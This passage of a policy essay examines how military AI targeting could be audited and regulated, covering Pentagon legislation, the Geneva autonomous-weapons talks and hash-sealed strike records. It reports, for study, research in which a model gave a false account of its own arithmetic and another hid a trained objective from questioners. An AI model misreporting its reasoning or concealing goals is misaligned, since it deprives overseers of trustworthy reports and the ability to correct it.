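An investigator who distrusts the stated reasons can rerun the system. With the exact model version, settings and inputs, she could delete the radio intercept and see whether the system still recommended striking the workshop. If the recommendation vanished, the intercept mattered, whatever the log said. With 40 pieces of evidence, she would need 40 such tests. Two pieces might each be enough alone, though, and then removing either one would change nothing. Testing every pair would take

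40 × 39 / 2 = 780

more runs, which is easy for a computer. Models often give different answers to the same input, so she would have to repeat each run several times. A law that wants useful records should require the Pentagon to keep the model itself as well as its output. Kelly's list of records doesn't mention it.

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could provide evidence of how it reached an answer, which logs and reruns do not. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get the correct answer, 95. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its response described the standard method of carrying the one. That explanation was false, but there was no sign of intent to deceive.

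In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only question the model, failed. Most outside investigators of a military strike would have the same access as the fourth team, or less.

The methods are still patchy. Lindsey and colleagues said that theirs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers also have to name the internal patterns they find, which is manageable for "school" or "Texas" but may be impossible for a concept that only a superhuman planner uses. A narrower use, checking the system's log against patterns already identified, is more realistic. If the system logs a building as an arms depot while its patterns linked to schools are strongly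 active, it should hold the strike and alert a person. This check doesn't require a complete account of the system's reasoning, but it might not catch a false label that the system had simply accepted, as may have happened at Minab.

### Near misses and nuclear launches

The Senate committee also wanted a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill would include cases where a system chose a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Recording near misses is valuable because they are far more common than disasters and leave the evidence intact. The bill is modelled on aviation safety reporting. NASA runs the best-known scheme in American civil aviation, separately from the regulator that punishes pilots, and publishes reports with the names removed. The Pentagon, by contrast, would run the bill's repository itself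 and brief Congress in secret.

Near-miss reports in a repository must also reach the people choosing targets, or they would be no more use than the analyst's 2019 note about the Minab school. The repository would also omit mistakes that nobody recognised, which are likely to include a superhuman system's subtlest ones.

The clearest limit in the June text is its ban on using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon", with no exception for practicality or system design. The ban would apply however good the machine's judgment became. According to the Arms Control Association, the text leaves out the ban on nuclear targeting by AI that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed. AI could also still interpret warning data and advise the president. If a system with an excellent record reported an incoming attack and recommended launching within ten minutes, the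 president would formally decide, but would have even less chance to check the machine than the brigade commander had.

### The case for speed

Supporters of faster adoption argue that delay also kills people. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* says that procurement of new technology is slow and that lessons from modern battlefields reach American training late and incomplete. In June 2026 a presidential order told the military to speed up its use of AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth compares cheap drones to the English longbows that beat a larger, armoured French army at Agincourt in 1415. If an army spends two years approving a drone, the enemy may learn to jam it in two months, and soldiers will die because a weapon they needed was still in a laboratory. Jamming also strengthens the case for autonomy, since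 a drone that depends on a human operator is useless once the enemy cuts the link.

The speed argument is strong for interceptors and for drones that hunt armoured vehicles at the front, where waiting is dangerous and there are few civilians. It is much weaker for a list of buildings drawn up before a war. The school in Minab had been a school for at least ten years, so nobody needed to decide within minutes whether to strike it. Speed is also a poor objection to record-keeping, because logging adds almost no time to a strike. It is mainly an argument against senior reviews and long trials, which the Pentagon has been cutting.

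### Who would apply the rules

The June text relies heavily on the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. The office would have to ensure that autonomous systems perform as expected against adaptive enemies. Kelly's bill would go further and forbid fielding an unsupervised autonomous weapon until the director certified it, and it would require retesting after any significant software update or change of surroundings. The retesting rule would cover a weapon moved from the open sea to a harbour town, a change that would not require a new review under some readings of Article 36.

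In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. Preparing 30,000 test cases for one version of one system, at two hours each, would occupy all 46 people for more than eight months. The office would have to either certify weapons on much thinner evidence or cause the kind of delay that Hegseth wants to remove.

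Some of the testing may move to the people who want the weapons. The Senate committee's draft permitted a new robotic and autonomous systems command, and a committee staff member told Breaking Defense (2026) that it would receive "some test and evaluation authorities". PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the bill, goes further and says the commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems. A commander whose success depends on fielding drones quickly shouldn't have the last word on whether they are safe to field, even though operators know better than a distant office how jamming and mud affect a drone.

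Hegseth announced his own version, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on September 30. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets deadlines of January 7, 2027 for sending the president a choice of commander and October 1, 2027 for the command's first operations. The command's approved mission is to build unmanned weapons rapidly, at scale and at low cost. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress doesn't pass legislation.

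## The Geneva treaty talks and how compliance could be verified

The Pentagon's rules bind only the Pentagon, but since 2014 governments have met in Geneva to discuss rules on autonomous weapons that would apply to every army. On November 21, 2026, they gave themselves two more years to draft these rules, without deciding whether they will be legally binding. Even if they are, each army will want to know whether its rivals are obeying them. That could be hard to check, because a permitted drone may differ from a forbidden one by only a few lines of software.

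### A convention run by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states, including the United States, Russia and China. Most of its rules are in separate protocols on particular weapons, such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers, and each state chooses which protocols to join. Campaigners often cite the laser protocol of 1995 because states banned the weapon before armies relied on it.

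Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others want. At the 2006 review conference, according to the United Nations record, Austria's delegate noted with concern that five years of intensive work on mines other than anti-personnel mines had produced no protocol. Governments frustrated by the consensus rule have twice negotiated elsewhere, agreeing treaties that banned anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way would probably be stricter than anything the Geneva talks can produce, but it would leave out the armies most likely to build a superhuman system.

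In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", leaving open whether it would be a treaty. A 2024 article, *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, called this mandate weak and said a few highly militarised states had used the consensus rule to dilute the group's reports. The group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report on September 4, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report left out some of the progress made but was a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty.

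### The November conference

The decision was up to the Convention's Seventh Review Conference, which ended after a night of bargaining. According to Jurist, a legal news service, members agreed that the expert group should develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and left the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until the end.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots slightly overstates support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, since Jurist describes the 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to one. The number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's own text, a narrower measure, rose from 42 in September 2025 to over 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision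 Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The United States preferred voluntary norms. At the group's March session, its delegation reportedly objected to the words "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgment and care" instead. A commander who sincerely trusted her system and approved everything it recommended could meet that standard.

Russia's delegate argued that existing law is enough, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting in September. He saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He also called human control an important element of compliance, but said each state should choose its own form of it. That would let an army call almost any arrangement human control. Russia wants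 the subject to stay in the Convention, where nothing can pass without Russian consent. Britain and China welcomed the report at the same meeting and asked for a next mandate that could win broad or general agreement.

Austria's delegate said more bluntly that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. He also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared.

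The Red Cross regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate negotiating mandate, and repeated its call for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control". The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, called the result a significant step forward in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The Swiss view has some merit, because the group's task has changed from listing elements to writing an instrument. But the same governments can still insist in 2028 that the instrument be voluntary. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, but In den Bosch had already said in March that this deadline would realistically be missed, according to ThePrint.

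### What the draft would demand of a superhuman weapon

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, is a draft that shows in some detail what the negotiators were working towards. UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office, lists several later versions, and Austria's complaint is a reason not to assume that states adopted the December wording.

The draft forbids using autonomous weapons "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term with the Red Cross's. States should provide that control partly by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". They should also ensure that the weapon can't significantly change its own mission parameters and that someone can deactivate it in time or it will disable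 itself.

Like the time and area limits in the Pentagon's directive, the draft's restrictions on area, duration and number of attacks would work however clever the weapon was. Suppose an officer sends a swarm into a ten-kilometre square for two hours and limits it to 12 attacks. Even if the swarm selects its targets badly, it can make at most 12 bad attacks, all inside the square. A restriction on target types is weaker, because it relies on the swarm's own classification of what is a tank.

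But these restrictions apply to each mission separately. A planning system could propose 40 such missions a day and choose the square for each. Each mission would have its own signature, but the army would be making up to 480 attacks a day under a plan that no officer understood. Planning software that fires nothing falls outside the draft's definition of an autonomous weapon, as do Maven and the brigade's decision-support system. No version of this text would have applied to the software behind the Minab strike.

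"Anticipated" is harder to apply than the limits on area and time. An army buys a superhuman system because it will make choices its officers would not have thought of, so they can't be expected to anticipate each one. They can still anticipate the range of its effects, just as someone playing against a chess program can't predict its next move but knows that its bishop will move diagonally. If the law requires only that, a superhuman weapon confined to a patch of empty sea could comply, but the same weapon in a town probably could not. If the law requires officers to foresee the effects of each attack, the clause would ban every superhuman weapon that chooses its own targets. States have not agreed on which reading is right.

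The draft also calls for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". This rejects the argument that a commander may leave the legal analysis to a machine. It does not require the human to be competent at that analysis or to have more than a few seconds for it.

In its August working paper, the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes two additions that would be much firmer: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule confining the rest to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks and warships. The furniture workshop could be a military objective only because of how the enemy was using it, and an opaque system is hardest to check when it judges how people use a building. Under the second rule, no autonomous weapon could attack the workshop, however high its software's confidence score. The drawback is that the rule would also protect real headquarters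 in ordinary buildings from autonomous weapons.

### A definition that depends on capability

A few hours before the group adopted its report, In den Bosch put on record how he understood the definition. According to a United Nations transcript of that meeting, also machine-made, he said the words "is capable of" apply to the whole definition, so it covers systems based on what they can do, whatever their designers built them for. The group had considered definitions based on purpose or primary function but had not adopted them.

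The choice of definition matters for a drone like the Altius, which can reportedly work alone but, according to its maker, does not. A definition based on how the owner uses the drone would exclude it, while one based on capability seems to include it.

In den Bosch also dealt with groups of targets. The people planning an attack have chosen the targets if they picked out a particular formation themselves, but the machine has chosen them if the planners named only a category and left it to find examples. That partly answers the puzzle of the drone swarm sent after a tank formation that has scattered. The swarm could keep hunting those tanks without counting as autonomous only if it could tell them from any other tanks in the area, which would be hard for a drone.

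Türkiye then read out a statement saying it would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant human control over every phase of a weapon's use. It added that the text must not become a step towards a binding instrument or be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) has the subtitle "Consensus Without Agreement?", and Türkiye's statement gives good reason to question whether the consensus reflected agreement.

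The December draft contains little about checking compliance. It calls for states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents, but it makes the exchange of weapons-review practices voluntary and provides for no inspectors.

### Missiles, chemicals and code

Older arms treaties could rely on weapons being physical objects. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles while inspectors from the other side watched, and American inspectors spent years at the gate of a missile factory in Votkinsk, checking vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile. Chemical weapons are harder to verify because a plant that makes pesticides can resemble one that makes nerve agent. Inspectors take samples and compare the plant's records with what went in and out. Converting a plant also takes months, and the chemicals leave traces.

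Autonomy leaves no comparable physical evidence. Two drones can have the same wings, cameras and missiles, and differ only in whether the program waits for a person before it fires. The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann wrote in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013) that converting a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one might require only a software switch. They wrote the paper for a committee of scientists and scholars that campaigns for limits on military robots.

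Inspectors could ask to read the program. Armies would refuse, with some reason, because code that shows how a drone recognises a tank also shows an enemy how to disguise one. A clean inspection would also prove very little. Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible* that the owner could load a different version soon after the inspectors left. If the system is a learned one, even inspectors with a complete copy couldn't tell from its parameters what it would do.

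A ban on all armed drones would be easy to verify, because inspectors can see bomb bays and the mounting points under a wing. Altmann would prefer such a ban, but about 40 countries already own armed drones and he doesn't expect those countries to give them up.

Gubrud and Altmann thought testing might reveal cheating, because a powerful autonomous weapon would need large trials that are difficult to hide. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2013 because an army can do much of the testing in simulation. Satellite images also can't show whether a supervisor sitting at a console during a trial does anything.

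### One strike, sealed and reopened

Since nobody can show in advance that a drone won't attack by itself, Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking afterwards whether a person ordered each attack. Their treaty would ban fully autonomous weapons, with a narrow exception for last-second defences against missiles and shells. The army would keep a record of every attack by a remotely operated weapon, and a treaty organisation would keep only the record's cryptographic seal.

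The seal is a hash, a short code that a program computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different code. Nobody can reconstruct a long video file from its code.

Suppose the brigade commander decides to hit the furniture workshop with an armed drone. The times below are invented, but the steps follow the 2013 paper and Altmann's later version.

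| Time | What happens | What the army stores | What the sealed device stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:06:10 | The operator selects the workshop on the screen | Video of the screen and of the operator's hands, sensor data, the identities of operator and commander | Nothing yet |
| 14:06:58 | The operator gives the order to fire | The same, up to and including the order | A hash of the record and the time of the order |
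| 14:07:00 | The drone fires | The drone's own sensor and launch data | On the drone: a hash of that data, the time of firing and, moments later, the console's code |
| Two weeks later | Inspectors visit the base | No change | They copy the codes and times |
| Five months later | The treaty organisation asks about the strike | The army hands over the record | The organisation computes the hash again and compares |

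Gubrud and Altmann call the sealed device a "glass box" because its design would be public and the other side could examine it. The inspectors wouldn't see the video during the fighting. If someone in the army later cut out the seconds when the screen showed a family entering the yard, the edited video's hash wouldn't match the original hash.

An army might try to prepare two records with the same hash, an honest one and a flattering one, and choose between them later. With a modern 256-bit hash, it would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find such a pair. At 10²¹ attempts a second, roughly the pace of all the world's Bitcoin mining, that would take about 11 billion years. But mathematicians can find faster ways to break hash functions, so a treaty would need a way to replace the one it uses. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older standard.

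The times are also evidence. The order was entered at the console two seconds before the drone fired. If the drone had fired first, the order couldn't have caused the shot. The clocks have to agree to well under two seconds, or a faulty clock could make an innocent crew look guilty. The console's code on the drone also shows that the two were in contact, which would be hard to reconcile with a claim that the drone was fighting alone.

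Gubrud and Altmann say a thief who stole the collected codes would get only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show how often an army attacked and at what hours, so armies would probably insist on a delay before handing them over.

### What the seal leaves out

Neither the operator nor the commander in the workshop strike understood why the system had chosen the building. The record would show the operator selecting a building labelled "command post" and ordering the attack 48 seconds later, but it could not show whether either of them understood the choice.

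Gubrud and Altmann wanted a much stricter standard than requiring a human to press the button. They wrote that the commander must have enough information to judge the target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data", and must otherwise hold fire. No strike that depended on a superhuman system's judgment would pass, even if that judgment was correct. The record would help to enforce even this standard, but only by revealing violations. It can show that the raw footage never appeared on the operator's screen, or appeared for only 20 seconds, but even an hour of viewing would not prove that the operator understood it.

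A hash proves that nobody altered a record after sealing it, and says nothing about whether the record was true when sealed. An army could let the software choose and fire while a soldier pressed a button on cue for the camera. Altmann suggests looking for reactions that are too fast and for swarms that split into more groups than the operators could direct. Suppose four consoles account for 600 attacks in an hour. Each operator then had

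4 × 3,600 / 600 = 24 seconds

per attack, without a pause for the whole hour. That wouldn't prove cheating but it would be a very good reason to open the records. Altmann says plainly that the ways of cheating, and the defences against them, still need systematic study.

The attacks that leave no record at all are the worst problem. Imagine an army that makes 1,000 drone strikes, of which 50 are autonomous and come from drones it never registered. Inspectors can draw as many of the 950 sealed records as they like and will find every one in order. They have to start from the strikes instead. If outsiders can establish from wreckage, video and witnesses that strikes took place, inspectors could pick 50 of those at random and look for the matching codes. The chance that at least one has no code is about

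1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

The people who identified the missiles at Minab and named the dead worked this way, from public evidence. Such work is much harder at sea, at the front line, or in a country that has cut off the internet. A code can also be missing for innocent reasons, such as the destruction of the drone. Altmann's separate procedure for weapons that blow themselves up in the attack would have them send their data to the control station beforehand.

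In the original proposal, the treaty organisation opens a record when there is enough evidence to support a suspicion. The chemical weapons treaty is a discouraging precedent. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, partly because an accusation is a serious diplomatic act. The most valuable change in Altmann's newer version seems to be that the organisation can also choose attacks at random, without accusing anyone.

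An army can also refuse to hand over a record, or say it was lost. The hash would at least prove that the record had existed, and a treaty could treat a missing record as a breach. After Minab, the Pentagon could withhold its findings for months without breaking any such rule. A sealed copy of what Maven displayed about the school, and of who approved the target, would have prevented anyone from altering the file undetected during that time, though it would not have forced the Pentagon to publish anything. The 2013 scheme covers the moment of firing on remotely operated weapons, so states would have to extend it to the screens on which staff approve target lists, where the same hashes would work.

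### Verifying AI through its chips

Researchers who study agreements about AI in general have looked for something physical to inspect, and most have settled on computer chips. Training the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make, in large buildings that draw a great deal of power.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through protected channels for whistleblowers. The idea is that a cheat who defeats one layer still has to defeat the others. If each layer had only a 30% chance of catching a violation, and the layers were fully independent, at least one would catch it about 88% of the time. Baker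 and colleagues caution that many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

A monitoring device could work rather like the glass box, by sealing hashes of the data going into and out of a group of chips. Inspectors would later pick a few moments at random, rerun the computation from those moments on a machine both sides trusted, and check whether the results matched. A match could show that a data centre was doing the work its owner had declared.

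Looking for large groups of chips is a promising way to detect the training of AI models. Suppose a new model takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips, working at 30% of their top speed, would need about 39 days, and the building that housed them would be hard to hide. Sixteen such chips would need about 67 years.

Even a very strict monitoring threshold could miss the military use of a finished model. In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, proposed a draft treaty that would require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. Suppose an army runs a targeting model on exactly 16. The equipment would fit in a lorry and fall outside the monitoring rule. If the model needs 200 billion operations for each token (a word or piece of a word), then at the same efficiency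 the chips could process about two billion tokens a day. For 1,000 targets, that is two million tokens each, several times the length of the main treaties on the laws of war. Even at a tenth of that efficiency, the army would have enough tokens to assess each target at length.

Monitoring devices also can't easily show what a computation is for. A language model performs much the same operations whether it is translating an intercepted call or ranking buildings to bomb. Inspectors would have to see the inputs and outputs to tell the difference, and in a war those are among an army's most closely guarded secrets. The method is no use for small drones, because their onboard computers are far too weak to fall under any such treaty.

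Chip-based verification could help enforce a limit on building superhuman systems, but it could do little to control how an army uses one that already exists. A trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on a one-terabyte drive. Once someone has copied the model, it is too late to inspect the data centre where it was trained.

Rivals may learn more about military use from the layers of verification that depend on people. The engineers who wrote a drone's software know whether it has a mode that fires without an operator. Gubrud and Altmann propose national laws that would require soldiers and citizens to refuse to take part in violations and to report them. Reporting would take courage. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. A treaty that relied on people like him would have to make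 reporting to its inspectors legal in every member state, and armies would resist that at least as hard as they resist showing their code.

### Speed, cheating and obedience

Altmann thinks the strongest military reason for autonomous weapons is reaction time. An attack drone flying at 50 metres a second comes a kilometre closer while an officer takes 20 seconds to approve a shot. This delay hardly matters against an enemy who can't shoot back, but it may decide who survives a fight between equals. Each side in such a fight will also suspect that the other has already stopped requiring an officer's approval.

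A government weighing whether to cheat can compare what it gains, G, with the chance of detection, p, multiplied by what it loses if others find out, L. Cheating pays if

G > p × L

In peacetime, the gain from cheating (G) is small because the state isn't fighting anyone, and the loss if caught (L) includes sanctions and a new arms race. Once a serious war starts, cheating may decide who wins, and the enemy is already inflicting most of the harm counted in L. Altmann's records come out months after the attack, when the war may already be over.

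The submarine rules of the 1930s are an uncomfortable precedent for limits on military AI. The main naval powers agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before putting its crew and passengers in a place of safety. To obey, a submarine generally had to surface, which gave up its main advantage. Within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan. Making a fast weapon wait for a slower human would involve the same kind of sacrifice. More recently, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, have left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

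Other bans have lasted without inspectors. Gubrud and Altmann list those on expanding bullets, weapons whose fragments don't show up on X-rays, and blinding lasers. Armies gave up very little by accepting them, which probably explains why the bans have lasted better than anything in the treaties does.

Some limits on superhuman weapons would also be a small sacrifice for armies. Generals don't want a weapon that redraws its own mission area, ignores an order to stop or keeps fighting after a ceasefire. Two swarms that react to each other in fractions of a second could start a war that neither government chose, which is one of Altmann's main reasons for thinking a ban would make states safer. The parts of the December draft on mission parameters, deactivation, area and duration mostly contain measures a sensible army would want for its own weapons. States might follow these without much verification,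 and they would have more reason to as the weapons get better at outthinking their operators.

A weapon can obey its operators and still break the law. A government that orders its swarm to clear a district of every adult man also wants perfect obedience. Self-interest gives governments much more reason to accept limits that protect their armies from their own weapons than limits that protect civilians from those armies. Human approval of each attack is the hardest limit to justify by self-interest, because it slows attacks and mostly benefits people on the other side.

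Altmann suggests that states could start sealing records before any treaty exists, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. This would take little extra work, because armies already record their drone strikes. An army that expected false accusations would have a reason to join, since it could open a record and prove the file was the original. But while the scheme was voluntary, an army with something like Minab to hide could stay out.
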